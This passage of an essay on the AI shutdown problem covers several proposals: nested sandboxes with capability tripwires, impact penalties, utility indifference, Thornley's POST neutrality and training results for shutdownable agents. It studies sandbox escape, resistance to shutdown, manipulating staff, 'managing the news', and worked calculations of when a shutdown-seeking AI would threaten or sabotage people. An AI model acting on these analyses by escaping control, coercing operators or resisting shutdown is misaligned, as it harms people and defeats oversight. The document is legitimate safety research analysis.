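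His design puts one sandbox inside another. The inner one is the weak sandbox, with an off switch just outside it. The outer sandbox surrounds both, and the designers make it as strong and as slow to escape from as they can. An AI that escapes the inner sandbox can therefore reach the switch immediately, but it would have to escape the much stronger outer sandbox to reach the rest of the world.

To be useful, the AI also needs a way to communicate with people, such as text messages. This weakens both sandboxes, because the AI might persuade somebody to help it escape. Conitzer proposes adding more exits from the inner sandbox, one for each capability that would worry the designers. For internet access, he suggests a public website that opens the inner sandbox, or shuts the AI down, as soon as anyone visits it. For manipulation, he suggests puzzles about what other people are thinking, which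 should be easier than manipulating a real person.

He thinks the website might deal with manipulation too, since an AI that could talk people into something dangerous could surely get one of them to visit a web page. But if their employer has told staff never to open that page, persuading them to open it may be harder than persuading them to copy a file or change a setting. An AI could then be capable of dangerous manipulation without being able to use the exit that is supposed to detect it.

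The 2023 post *Mr. Meeseeks as an AI capability tripwire* describes a similar scheme with three kinds of puzzle. One measures general ability. Another lies slightly outside the subject the AI is supposed to think about, to detect whether its thinking has begun to spread beyond that subject. The last is visible only to an AI that understands its own situation. The first problem the post raises is that suitable puzzles may not exist, because any puzzle that a useful AI can't solve may be so hard that an AI able to solve it is already dangerous.

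To get work out of the AI in the meantime, Conitzer would either give it a secondary goal or promise to shut it down in return for good work. A commenter on the Meeseeks post objects that the promise amounts to a threat to keep the AI running if it refuses. If people build such AIs only because they expect them to give in, they would never have built one that was certain to refuse, and the AI would have preferred not to be built. A clever enough AI might therefore refuse on principle. The post's author replies that the AI would want to do the task for its own sake but want shutdown more, as in Conitzer's first option. That answers the objection, but it gives the AI a reason to put off shutdown until the task is done.

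The failsafe breaks the usual rule that an AI shouldn't try to cause its own shutdown. Thorstad leaves that rule out of his version of the shutdown problem because he doesn't assume it is bad for an AI to encourage shutdown when its actions would otherwise lead to catastrophe. By that standard, we should judge the two sandboxes on whether the AI would stop in time and do no damage while bringing about its shutdown.

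### To press the button, to be off, or to be off by pressing it

The table shows which outcomes would satisfy Conitzer's suggested goal, to press the button and thereby be off, and which would satisfy each of the two simpler goals it combines.

| What the AI does | Wants a press | Wants to be off | Wants to be off by pressing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presses the working button and stops | Yes | Yes | Yes |
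| Disconnects the button, presses it and keeps running | Yes | No | No |
| Blows up the building without pressing the button | No | Yes | No |
| Disconnects the button, presses it, then blows up the building | Yes | Yes | No |

The last row shows why "thereby" matters. An AI that wanted a press and also wanted to be off would be satisfied with a useless press followed by an explosion. Under Conitzer's wording, the press has to be what turns it off.

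This is the best of the three, and it prevents the simplest disasters. However, it doesn't limit what the AI may do to reach the button, and it assumes that the button stays as the designers built it. An AI that didn't trust the button could wire it to a bomb, and it would still be shutting itself off by pressing the button. Conitzer would also tell the AI that it should preferably leave only the inner sandbox and should definitely not shut down by breaking out of the outer one. But a preference only helps if the AI gives it enough weight against its top goal of being off.

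### What a proof would need

Conitzer also asks what would have to be true for the failsafe to be certain to work. He describes an AI by its capabilities vector, a list of scores for its various skills. Suppose there are just two, hacking and persuasion, and that an AI scoring 8 and 6 would be dangerous. He then makes four assumptions, which have to hold for every dangerous combination of scores:

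- **1(a)** Some combination that is lower on every score, say 5 and 4, is enough to break out of the inner sandbox, and so is anything above it.
- **1(b)** People will at some point try an AI that lies between the two, say at 6 and 5, and finish evaluating it before they try a more powerful one.
- **1(c)** That AI will immediately break out and press the button.
- **1(d)** People will then immediately stop creating stronger AIs.

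The informal theorem is that, if these assumptions hold, people will never create a dangerous AI. The proof is by contradiction. Suppose they did create the dangerous AI, which scores 8 and 6. They must already have tested the AI that scores 6 and 5, which could break out, did so at once and pressed the button. They would then have stopped and not created the dangerous one.

The first assumption fails if the designers overlook a capability, because they won't have built an exit for it. For example, an AI that scores 9 for persuasion and 1 for hacking may be dangerous, but it will never open a cryptographic lock, so it needs an exit that it can reach by persuasion.

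A sudden jump breaks 1(b). If one training run takes an AI from 4 and 3 straight to 8 and 6, nobody tests the version that would have given the warning. A rival company could also break 1(b) by building the stronger AI while the first company is still evaluating the weaker one.

1(c) fails if the AI simply waits. The AI might have learned in training to finish every task first, or ended up with a goal its designers didn't intend. It might also appear to have the right goal only in the situations its evaluators check. The theorem assumes the AI wants the right thing in the right way, but doesn't show how to achieve this.

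Assumption 1(d) fails if people carry on. It is the least technical of the assumptions and possibly the least likely to hold, given how much money a more capable AI might make.

Conitzer says he aims to show how hard it would be to make a foolproof design. He is more hopeful that adding a shutdown goal to other safety measures can help and never hurts. The designers may miss one dangerous skill, but another may happen to trigger a shutdown first. He says even this smaller claim can't be proved in general, because an AI that escaped and kept running might turn out to be good for people. He would therefore assume that people want any AI with an uncomfortable level of capability to shut down. The claim also assumes that wanting shutdown doesn't itself cause harm. An AI that would otherwise have done its job quietly might use a bomb because of this goal.

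### Can "quickly, gracefully and with little effect" be specified?

The best protection against the bomb would be a goal that excludes it, as Conitzer's "gracefully and quickly" is meant to. Designers can specify speed fairly easily by making the AI impatient, but speed conflicts with grace. The LessWrong page *impact measures* describes an agent that earns a reward for crossing a room. If the reward is worth less the later it comes, the agent's best policy is to sprint across and make a huge mess.

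Designers can't deal with this by listing every kind of mess. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) describes it as a version of the frame problem, since each action has too many effects for anyone to penalise each bad one individually. Researchers have therefore looked for general measures of impact. One of the best known is attainable utility preservation, which *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) proposed for agents whose designers may have given them the wrong reward.

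The measure uses the idea that a big change to the world makes many goals easier or harder to achieve. The designers choose a set of auxiliary goals, which can be random. For each one, they work out how well the agent could achieve it after taking some action, and how well it could achieve it after doing nothing. The differences, added up with their signs ignored, are the penalty. The agent's score for the action is then

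R − λ × (total difference) ÷ (total after doing nothing)

Here R is the reward for the action, and λ (lambda) is a number that sets how cautious the agent should be.

Turner and colleagues tested this in five small grid worlds. An ordinary learning agent failed in three of them, where it pushed a crate into a corner from which it couldn't be retrieved, bumped into a person and disabled its off switch. The full version of their agent avoided all of this with as few as five random goals. It also passed two tests for strange behaviour that a penalty might cause, such as rescuing a vase for a reward and then putting it back to be smashed. A simpler version, which had no model of the world for looking ahead, still disabled the off switch because its penalty compared the action with doing nothing for only one step, and the shutdown was two steps away. In later work on larger environments, Turner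 and colleagues found that one random goal could be enough to avoid many side effects.

These results are good for an agent with an ordinary task, but shutdown causes a problem. In the grid worlds, reaching the goal ended the episode, after which the agent could achieve nothing. The penalty was therefore as large as the total after doing nothing, and the agent's score for finishing was 1 − λ. When λ was above 1, the agent never finished. Shutting down has the same effect on an AI's abilities, so the formula treats it as a very high-impact action.

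Suppose a factory robot has three auxiliary goals, and the figures show how well it could achieve each one after various actions.

| Action | Clean floor | Making widgets | Reaching the loading bay | Penalty before multiplying by λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Spill paint | 4 | 7 | 2 | 0.35 |
| Press the off switch | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Blow up itself and the factory | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

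With λ at 0.67, the default in the experiments, and a reward of 1 for shutdown, the robot scores 0.33 both for pressing the switch and for the explosion. The measure is based on what the robot itself can still achieve. A robot that is off can achieve nothing, whether or not the factory is still standing, so the formula doesn't distinguish a graceful shutdown from a catastrophic one.

The penalty could still discourage a long preparation. It counts gaining an ability as much as losing one, and *Low impact agency* (2023), a review of such methods, notes that this gives the agent a reason not to amass power or improve itself. An AI that began by taking over a data centre would be penalised for it. Designers could make the final act count properly by measuring what the people left behind can achieve, rather than what the AI can, but they would then need a model of those people and their goals,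 which is the kind of problem a shutdown goal was supposed to avoid.

Turner and colleagues wanted an agent that accepts shutdown but has no reason to shut itself down. The formula suits that aim much better than it suits building a shutdown-seeking AI, which they weren't trying to do. Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) uses an extended version of the formula in a design with five ranked goals. Low impact ranks fourth, after deferring to people, keeping the off switch accessible and telling the truth, and before the task.

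The measure also has practical limits. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, say that designers have to calculate the best achievable result for every auxiliary goal, have no principled way of choosing λ, and get no guarantee about how often the agent will do something harmful. They propose a replacement that adjusts caution according to how often things go wrong. They admit that it is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes, and an AI that causes harm in shutting down may do so only once.

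In the discussion under the Meeseeks post, the author hopes that "shut yourself down immediately", without successors or elaborate plans, will be an unusually easy goal to give an AI. A commenter replies that the goal is easy to state in words, but that current machine learning methods are too crude to express it reliably. Evidence from attainable utility preservation suggests the commenter is right about the difficulty of specifying "with little effect". Designers can roughly specify "quickly", and they can cover part of "gracefully" by naming the button.

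### Raising the barrier and depending on the AI

Suppose the failsafe works and the AI switches itself off after breaking out of the inner sandbox. Conitzer worries that the staff might then make the inner sandbox a little stronger and start the AI again, which would make the failsafe pointless. They could instead study what happened and continue only once they understood it.

If an AI can escape the inner sandbox at a skill level of 5 and becomes dangerous at 8, the designers have a margin of 3. Each time the AI escapes and they raise the skill needed to escape by 1, the margin shrinks by 1. After three escapes the margin is gone, and an AI that gets out is already dangerous, but the first three escapes were harmless and may have made the staff more confident. Competition makes this worse, because a company that stops to investigate may fall behind one that doesn't. Conitzer makes the fair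 point that the same is true of any safety plan that relies on shutting down an AI when something looks wrong.

Early shutdowns pose a particular difficulty for Goldstein and Robinson, whose plan is to learn from each failure, adjust the environment and start again. They see an early shutdown as a sign that people aren't yet good enough at designing environments. Under Conitzer's theorem, it is the signal to stop. Either interpretation can be right, depending on whether the shutdown was due to a badly made lock or a dangerous skill. The staff have to work out which it was, and they have a financial interest in blaming the lock.

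Companies may also decline to use the method. An AI that wants shutdown above everything might look for a way out instead of working, and Conitzer can imagine this happening if someone simply gave the goal to one of today's language models. He thinks designers can set things up so that the AI does best by giving up after a short try and working on its task for a good while. Thorstad argues that technical solutions to the shutdown problem tend to carry a high safety tax, meaning they make the AI worse at its work. Goldstein and Robinson suggest avoiding the tax by using shutdown-seeking AIs to test the development process and then releasing AIs with other goals. They acknowledge that the released AIs would have no tripwire.

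The opposite danger is that the AI works well for years, people come to depend on it, perhaps for their survival, and then it finds a way to shut itself down. Conitzer recommends puzzles that an AI either solves straight away or never solves, so that it can't succeed after a decade of effort. People could also fall back on an earlier, less capable AI if the loss wasn't too sudden. But that might not work if the AI managed to shut itself down because of some change in the world, such as a widely publicised discovery, since earlier AIs could then use the same discovery.

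## The case for an AI that neither seeks nor avoids shutdown

An AI that works well for years and then switches itself off does so because it prefers being off. The same preference gives it a reason to threaten people who keep it running. Some researchers therefore want an AI with no preference about shutdown. In the formula R + p × (S − R), this means making S equal to R, so that p, the chance of a press, no longer affects the agent's score.

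### Utility indifference

Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote the 2015 paper with Soares, had already proposed a way to do this. His method, utility indifference, adds a correction to the agent's score whenever someone presses the button:

correction = expected value of the task if nobody presses − expected value of shutting down if somebody does

In the earlier example, the task was worth 0.6 and shutdown was worth 1. The correction is −0.4, so the agent scores 0.6 for shutting down, the same as for its task, and gives up nothing to get the button pressed. Without the correction, it would give up as much as 0.4. If a setback cuts the task's value to 0.3, the correction becomes −0.7 and the two scores are equal again.

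Because the scores always match, the agent plans as if nobody will press the button. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) notes that the agent will make long-term investments even when people are almost certain to shut it down before the investments pay off. It also has no reason to keep the button working. Suppose it could raise the task's value to 0.61 by using the copper wire from the button. The correction would raise the score for a press to 0.61 as well, so the agent would take the wire.

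Utility indifference can even bring back the motive for sabotage. Suppose a fair coin toss will decide whether the task is worth 0.9 or 0.3, and the agent can arrange beforehand for something to frighten the staff into pressing the button if the value is 0.3. The button then stays unpressed only when the task is worth 0.9, so the correction raises the score for a press to 0.9 too. The agent's expected score rises from 0.6 to 0.9 although the odds of the toss are unchanged, and it would give up almost 0.3 to make the arrangement. Soares and colleagues call this "managing the news".

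### Three theorems about the button

Thornley's 2024 paper asks which agents will interfere with a shutdown button at all. His First Theorem concerns an agent that can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one, where the choice affects only the chance of a press. He assumes six things about the agent:

- Its preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is on offer.
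- It thinks at least one step ahead and predicts its own later choices.
- It doesn't mind tampering with the button as such.
- If it is indifferent between two outcomes, it doesn't care how probability is divided between them.
- If it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- It prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers a higher chance of X and a lower chance of Y.

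Such an agent reliably tries to keep the shutdown button from being pressed if it prefers to stay on, and to get the button pressed if it prefers to be off.

The Second Theorem concerns how often a useful agent will have such a preference. It keeps the conditions about other options and consistent ranking, and adds completeness, which means that for any two options the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. If the agent is indifferent between X and Y and prefers Z to X, it also prefers Z to Y.

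Thornley illustrates this with an agent that discovers facts. A short run and a long run might each yield zero to five facts, which makes 36 possible pairs of one short run and one long run. Between runs of the same length, the agent prefers the one with more facts, so it can be indifferent between the two runs in at most six of these pairs.

Suppose an agent is indifferent between a short run with four facts and a long run with three. If the long run instead offers a fourth fact, the agent prefers it and, by the First Theorem, tries to prevent a press of the shutdown button. If the short run instead offers a fifth fact, the agent tries to cause a press. So even if designers make the agent exactly indifferent in one situation, a slight change in what either run offers will end that indifference.

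The Third Theorem assumes completeness, consistent ranking and independence from other options, and that the agent cares only about how well it does at each step and when the button is pressed. It also assumes that the agent is patient enough to sometimes accept less now for more later. Such an agent will in some cases do worse at its task early on to prevent or cause a later press of the button.

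For example, an agent might prefer finding 101 facts tomorrow to finding 50 today, and not care about an extra day in which it finds nothing. It will give up today's 50 facts to prevent a shutdown that would stop it finding tomorrow's 101. Patience has the same effect on an agent that wants to be off. Suppose the agent can score 50 today but will lose 20 tomorrow if it is still running, and it would lose 10 of today's points by forcing a shutdown. A patient agent forces the shutdown, because that leaves it with 40 points and carrying on would leave it with 30. An agent that values tomorrow's points at a tenth of today's carries on working, because it counts tomorrow's loss as only 2 and so values carrying on at 48.

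Making agents impatient would therefore help, but an agent that ignores the future is of little use. Thornley looks for another condition that designers could make an agent violate. Utility indifference violates the condition about other options, because its correction depends on what the agent can do. Designers could also train the agent to dislike tampering, but he doubts they could tell whether the dislike was general enough. An agent trained not to block the button might still build a decoy button or make threats. The dislike might also be too weak to stop the agent from taking an unusually good opportunity to tamper.

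Thorstad thinks this worry assumes too much. An agent that cares about people's wishes will care whether it tampers with the button after they have asked it to stop. Designers need to train a separate dislike of tampering only if the agent is already prepared to ignore those wishes. This is a reasonable reply when the concern is an AI that resists shutdown, but it helps less with an AI that wants to be shut down, since that AI may act before anyone has asked it for anything.

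### Preferences only between runs of equal length

In his 2025 paper, Thornley proposes dropping the requirement that an agent's preferences be complete. He gives the example of someone who always chooses mint ice cream with chocolate chips over plain mint, but picks at random between pistachio and either kind of mint. If this person were exactly indifferent between pistachio and plain mint, they would prefer mint with chocolate chips to pistachio.

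Thornley wants an AI to have a gap of this kind between any two runs of different lengths, where a run's length is the time until shutdown. He calls this condition Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST. A paperclip-making AI would prefer a two-day run with 20 paperclips to a two-day run with 19. But it would have no preference between a one-day run with one paperclip and a two-day run with a million. "Prefers" here means the AI reliably chooses one option, and "has no preference" means it chooses at random.

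Thornley argues that this wouldn't make a competent agent decide at random whether to sabotage the building, because an agent deployed in the world never gets to choose a run's length outright. Whatever it does, it should give some probability to every length, since it might be wrong about what people will do. So it chooses between actions that make the same lengths more or less likely.

He then assumes that an agent won't give anything up to shift probability between outcomes if it has no preference between them. If a spinning wheel decides which ice cream you get and you have no preference among its flavours, you won't bribe the seller to favour one. Together with POST, this implies what he calls Neutrality, which means the agent never gives anything up to change the chances of different run lengths.

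For example, suppose an AI that earns money for its user could either work normally or spend part of the first morning frightening the staff into shutting it down that evening.

| Action | Earnings if the run lasts one day | Earnings if it lasts two days | Chance that it lasts one day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | $10 | $20 | 10 per cent |
| Sabotage | $9 | $19 | 90 per cent |

1. Both actions leave some chance of a one-day run and some chance of a two-day run.
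2. If the run lasts one day, the AI prefers the $10 from working to the $9 from sabotage.
3. If the run lasts two days, it prefers $20 to $19.
4. Sabotage makes a one-day run more likely, but the AI has no preference between a one-day run and a two-day run, so this counts neither for nor against it.
5. Sabotage therefore costs the AI a dollar and gains it nothing, so it works.

A shutdown-seeking AI that wanted to be off by the first evening would choose sabotage, because that would give it a 90 per cent chance of success instead of 10 per cent. The neutral AI also won't give anything up to stay on. In Thornley's example, an AI expects 1.8 paperclips if it resists shutdown and 1.2 if it allows it. But however long it runs, resisting would leave it with one paperclip fewer than it would otherwise have made in that time, so it allows the shutdown.

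An AI that neither seeks nor avoids shutdown won't resort to sabotage if doing so would set back its own work at all. Even a threatening email takes time it could have spent on its task. The AI leaves the staff alone to avoid wasting that time, not out of concern for them.

### How a neutral agent would behave otherwise

An ordinary expected-utility maximiser weights an action's value at each run length by how likely the action makes that length. With a few more assumptions, Thornley derives that a neutral agent instead uses weights its actions can't change. It behaves like a person who is certain they can't affect when they die. Such a person would still save for the future, and so would the agent. Suppose it can earn $1 today and nothing tomorrow, or nothing today and $3 tomorrow. With equal weights on one-day and two-day runs, the first option scores 1 and the second 1.5, so the agent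 waits for the $3.

An agent that is neutral about when it is shut down might also be reckless. Thornley imagines an agent that can earn its user $1 by working or $2 by stealing, and that earns another $100 if it is still running the next day. Stealing carries a 99 per cent chance of shutdown before then, and working a 1 per cent chance. For any given shutdown time, stealing earns a dollar more than working, so the neutral agent steals. Its user's expected earnings are then about $3, instead of the $100 expected from working.

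The agent doesn't want to be shut down, but the prospect doesn't deter it either, so it could still make threats or do damage if this helped with its ordinary task. Thornley replies that it will at least let people shut it down, and that if it steals, for example, they can then retrain it to care about not stealing. They can repeat this as often as they need to, which is an advantage over an AI that resists shutdown. Retraining works for theft, but less well for harm that people can't undo.

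Thornley suggests defining shutdown as receiving a particular signal. Under that definition, a robot wrecked by running into traffic would not have shut down. It would only have lost the work it could have done before the signal came, so the robot has a reason to wait for the cars to pass. A neutral AI with a bomb would have the same reason not to blow itself up, unlike the shutdown-seeking AI that counts its own destruction as success.

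### Training agents to be neutral

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, introduced a reward meant to produce this behaviour. The agent faces the same scenario many times without being able to remember its earlier choices. Each time, its reward is

λ^(n − (i − 1) ÷ k) × (its score ÷ the best possible score for a run of that length)

Here i is the number of the current round, k is the number of available run lengths, n is the number of times the agent has already chosen this length, and λ is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose λ is 0.9 and, over four rounds, the agent has chosen the long run three times and the short run once. In the fifth round, choosing the long run multiplies its reward by 0.9, and choosing the short run multiplies it by about 1.11. The agent would do well to alternate, but it can't remember what it did last time, so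 its best policy is to choose a length at random and then do as well as it can within that length.

Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, extended this from very simple agents to neural networks and language models. In April they reported that a fine-tuned language model had scored nearly the maximum for neutrality. They have since found that the order of the options partly explained some of their language-model results. In the version updated on 7 October 2026, they repeat the tests with larger models, shuffle the options and let the models reason before answering.

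The neural-network agents move around small grids collecting coins, and can press a button that delays shutdown. The language models read descriptions of tasks and choose when to be shut down and how good their work will be. In one training example, a model can stop after 50,000 steps with an analysis that scores 5 or 3, or after 100,000 steps with one that scores 9 or 7. It should choose at random between the 5 and the 9, and never choose the 3 or the 7. The researchers trained each language model on 2,048 such prompts and tested it on 500 others that described kinds of tasks it hadn't seen.

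Neutrality is measured as the entropy of the model's choice of length, −Σ P(length) × log₂ P(length). With two lengths, this is 0 if the model always chooses the same one and 1 if it chooses each half the time. Usefulness is the model's score as a share of the best possible score for the length it chose. The table compares the new reward with an ordinary one on the test sets.

| System | Neutrality, ordinary reward | Neutrality, new reward | Usefulness, ordinary reward | Usefulness, new reward |
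|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid agent (PPO training) | 0.000 | 0.747 | 0.667 | 0.742 |
| Grid agent (A2C training) | 0.000 | 0.769 | 0.635 | 0.742 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.031 | 0.798 | 1.000 | 0.995 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.020 | 0.759 | 1.000 | 0.998 |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 0.058 | 0.648 | 0.999 | 0.990 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.036 | 0.880 | 0.999 | 0.993 |

The new reward made the grid agents more useful on unfamiliar grids, which surprised the researchers, but the ordinary agents did better on the grids they had trained on. A model that chose one length about 79 per cent of the time would get a neutrality score of 0.75, so these systems choose at random but still lean towards one length.

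The purpose of random choice is to make a model unwilling to sacrifice anything to influence shutdown. The researchers tested the language models for this with a kind of question that wasn't in their training. In one example, a model is writing a legal brief and has a 65 per cent chance of an early shutdown. It can spend time on a script that cuts this to 25 per cent, but the brief will then be two points worse whenever shutdown comes. The script raises the expected score from 5.1 to 5.5, so an ordinary maximiser would write it, but a neutral agent wouldn't.

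Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, the new reward lowered the share of answers in which a model gave something up to influence shutdown by 5 to 20 percentage points across the four models. When there was less to gain from influencing shutdown, the share fell by 17 to 27 points. This is the most encouraging result, because the models had never been trained to refuse such trades. But Neutrality means never giving anything up for that influence, and a fall of 5 points is a modest step towards that. The models were also answering multiple-choice questions, and an agent with real access to its own servers would have many options that nobody had listed.

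### Whether neutrality would last

In the usual training environments, at least one of the best policies always involves no randomness, so ordinary training could remove the agent's random choice. The new reward avoids this by hiding the agent's earlier choices from the agent, but only while designers keep using that reward.

A capable agent might also fill the gaps in its own preferences. Suppose someone prefers mint chocolate chip to plain mint but has no preference between either and pistachio. They might swap mint chocolate chip for pistachio, then pistachio for plain mint, and end up with something worse than they started with. An agent that foresaw such trades might decide to rank every option. Thornley replies that it can avoid the loss by making a plan and sticking to it, so it doesn't need to change its preferences. Some philosophers think it irrational to let past choices bind you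 like this, but designers only need an agent that can stick to a plan.

Managing the news is a more awkward problem, because neutral agents do it too. Suppose a coin toss will decide whether an agent earns $30 or nothing on its second day, and it has a 90 per cent chance of reaching that day either way. The second days it reaches then earn $15 on average. If it first builds a device that cuts its chance of reaching the second day to 10 per cent when the toss brings bad news, that average rises to $27. The agent ignores the fall in how often it reaches a second day, so it may be willing to pay for the device.

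Thornley thinks this is unlikely to matter much in practice. Once the coin has landed, the agent won't spend resources to force a shutdown whatever the result, so it has to bind itself in advance, which uses resources and may be hard. He also considers an agent that rewrites its own preferences so that it shuts down at once unless it gets the very best news, and calls this "quite benign". That is true if the agent can reach its own off switch, but otherwise it has turned itself into a shutdown-seeking AI in most of the situations it expects to face.

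### Disturbing the button by accident

A neutral agent can still interfere with the button without meaning to. Thornley imagines one that builds a paperclip factory in the most convenient place, which happens to be on top of its only shutdown button. He suggests giving people several ways to shut it down, so that the agent is very unlikely to block them all by accident. But extra switches don't stop the agent from accidentally triggering one, and it won't give up anything to avoid doing so.

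The agent might also build helper agents that aren't neutral. Thornley points out that the easiest way to get a helper is to make an exact copy, which would be neutral too. To get a capable helper with different preferences, the agent would probably have to train one, and people could watch for that.

### The price of neutrality and the difficulty of training it

Thorstad objects that a neutral agent gives up too much. He compares it to someone who argues against paying their taxes on the grounds that, whether or not they go to jail, they will be better off having kept the money. That person ignores the fact that paying makes jail less likely, just as a neutral agent ignores the fact that it could do more if it ran for longer. Suppose the agent can collect one coin in a short run or 100 in a long one. If it chooses each half the time, it collects 50.5 coins on average and still gets a perfect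 score for usefulness.

Thornley answers a similar comparison, in which a car owner is asked for $10 to keep their windscreen from being smashed. Whether or not it is smashed, the owner would rather have kept the money, but paying makes a smashed windscreen much less likely. The owner should pay because they would rather lose $10 than the windscreen. The agent has no preference between a long run and a short one, so it makes no mistake by its own standards, but its user still loses almost half the coins. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* acknowledges that expected score would be closer to what people ordinarily mean by usefulness, but rejects it because an agent that maximised it would prefer longer runs and might resist shutdown. The loss is smaller when people decide how long the agent runs, because the agent then has no length to choose and can do its work.

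Goldstein and Robinson argue that exact indifference is harder to train than a wish for shutdown. Thornley's Second Theorem supports them on utility indifference, because an exact balance between two scores is easily upset. But POST doesn't need an exact balance. On Thornley's definition, an agent can choose the longer run 79 per cent of the time and still have no preference between the lengths.

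Such a lean is hard to interpret. If it comes from a weak wish for shutdown, the agent will still refuse any scheme that would badly damage its own work. But the agent doesn't take into account the harm a threat does to other people, and writing one may take only a few seconds. An almost neutral AI would be much less likely than a shutdown-seeking one to ruin its task to get itself shut down, but it might be just as willing to email a threat.

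## Threats and sabotage to make people press the button

Whether a shutdown-seeking AI would send a threatening email depends on what it expects people to do next and what it would gain by continuing its work.

### When a threat beats honest work

Suppose an AI wants only to be shut down, and consider some made-up numbers. If it does the work people give it, it has a 90 per cent chance of being shut down after 100 steps. If it makes a threat instead, it has a probability q of being shut down after one step, and no further chance if people refuse. Each step of delay multiplies the value of shutdown by 0.99.

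- Honest work: 0.9 × 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.33
- Threat: q × 0.99

The AI does better by threatening people once q, the probability that they give in, exceeds about 0.33, so it would threaten them even if they were nearly twice as likely to refuse.

If people give in to threats but make the AI wait a further 120 steps, a threat is worth q × 0.99¹²¹, or about 0.30 × q. To beat honest work, the probability q would have to be about 1.1, which is impossible, so the AI does the honest work. This holds only if the AI can do nothing during the delay. If a second threat could cut the delay to 20 steps, the first would be worth making whenever q was above about 0.41.

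An AI that doesn't mind waiting ignores the powers of 0.99 and only compares q with 0.9.

For an impatient AI, the length of the honest task matters a great deal.

| Length of the honest task | The threat wins if q is above | Shortest extra delay at which no threat can win |
|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 0.82 | 20 steps |
| 100 steps | 0.33 | 110 steps |
| 500 steps | 0.006 | 510 steps |

One commenter on Goldstein and Robinson's 2023 draft made the same point without numbers. The commenter thought the incentive to anger people might not be a major problem when the task is small and fairly easy. But people want very capable AIs for large tasks, such as automating alignment research, and it will be far easier for an AI to fail catastrophically than to finish one.

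The example also makes refusing look more effective than it is, because it assumes that the AI loses its only chance of shutdown if its threat fails. If people instead tell it to get back to work on the same terms as before, it loses only one step. The threat is then worth making if it has more than about a 0.5 per cent chance of success, and an AI that doesn't mind waiting would make it however small the chance. Ignoring threats is therefore a poor defence unless the AI loses something by making them.

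Slime Mold Time Mold ranks the task, shutdown and killing by difficulty but doesn't include threats. Threatening to kill somebody is easier than killing them, and may also be easier than the task.

### Demanding shutdown and demanding staples

Another commenter on the draft didn't see why a shutdown goal was any riskier than other goals that depend on what people do. The first commenter answered by comparing two AIs. One will blow up a building unless people shut it down, and the other will blow up the building unless people give it $100 for a staples factory.

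The first commenter found the staples AI less worrying for two reasons. First, people who receive a threat will try to switch off the machine that made it. That would end the staples AI's production, so it takes a risk by threatening anybody, whereas an AI that wants to be shut down gets what it wants. Second, people who pay the staples AI $100 have to trust it to keep its word. People who shut down the other AI can be more confident that giving in will end the harm, because they have stopped it from doing anything more.

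| What people do | The AI that wants staples | The AI that wants shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Meet the demand | Gets the money, and could still blow up the building | Gets what it wants and can do no more harm |
| Switch it off to protect themselves | Makes no more staples | Gets what it wants and can do no more harm |
| Refuse, and leave it running | Carries on making staples, and can threaten them again | Stays on, and can threaten them again |

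If people met the demand 30 per cent of the time, switched the AI off in self-defence 60 per cent of the time and did nothing the other 10 per cent, the staples AI would be twice as likely to be switched off as to get its $100. The shutdown-seeking AI would succeed 90 per cent of the time.

This difference matters because people can gain in a conflict by binding themselves in advance, as the economist Thomas Schelling showed in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). Someone who visibly can't pay a ransom, for example, is a poor target for kidnappers. People could bind themselves against the staples AI by making it impossible for staff to hand over money, and they could still switch the machine off. To bind themselves against the shutdown-seeking AI, they would have to promise to leave it running even after it had threatened to blow up a building. The AI has little reason to believe that promise,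 because they would want to break it as soon as the danger looked real.

The first commenter is right that the shutdown goal carries an extra risk, at least when people can only switch the AI off or leave it alone. In other cases, they might have an option such as cutting its network connections while keeping it on, which would protect them without giving the AI what it wants.

Complying with the AI's demand may not end the harm, because switching off the AI doesn't stop a bomb on a timer or a program it has already started on another machine. An AI that cares only about its own shutdown has no reason to want such harm to continue afterwards, but it also has no reason to prevent it.

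### Doing the harm instead of threatening it

The same commenter saw no compelling reason for the AI to stop at threats. Schelling's account of threats supports this. He describes a threat as a claim that you will do something if the other side refuses, even though you would then rather not do it. A kidnapper gains nothing by killing the hostage after the family has refused to pay, so he has to convince them he isn't bluffing. A shutdown-seeking AI doesn't have this problem, because if people ignore its threat, blowing up the building is still a good way to get them to switch it off.

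Staff who get a strange, threatening message from a piece of software may take it for a fault or a prank. If they understood the AI's goal, they would probably believe the threat and give in, and actual harm would be rare. Suppose instead that they would press the button only 20 per cent of the time after a threat, but 80 per cent of the time after real damage, and that doing the damage takes the AI three steps.

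- Threat: 0.2 × 0.99 ≈ 0.20
- Honest work: 0.33, as before
- Damage: 0.8 × 0.99³ ≈ 0.78

This AI would do the damage without threatening anybody. Schelling also noted that people can defeat a threat by making sure it never reaches them. That might work against a blackmailer, but if staff filter out this AI's threats, they leave it only damage, the more harmful of its two ways to get their attention.

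An AI that wants to be shut down can use harm and sabotage to convince people that it is dangerous and that they should turn it off. An ordinary saboteur tries not to get caught, but this AI needs people to know that it did the damage, since otherwise they might switch off the wrong machine. Its sabotage is therefore easier to trace than most, but no less harmful, because people trace the damage after it has happened.

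The commenter also expected the AI to prefer large harms to small ones because large harms make shutdown more likely, although it might keep enough operators alive to press the button. Another commenter on the draft suggested that arranging to kill thousands of people would certainly get the AI shut down. Whether the AI would go that far depends on how quickly people react to smaller harms. If a fire in a server room has a 97 per cent chance of making staff press the button today, an impatient AI won't spend a month preparing a massacre that has a 99.9 per cent chance, but a patient one will.

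The AI also has some reason to start with only part of the harm it could do and hold back the rest. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), Schelling points out that people give in to avoid damage still to come, so damage already done gives them no reason to. The commenter's argument similarly requires that the AI could do more harm if people left it running. An AI that has used its only bomb has less to bargain with, although people might still switch it off out of fear or anger.

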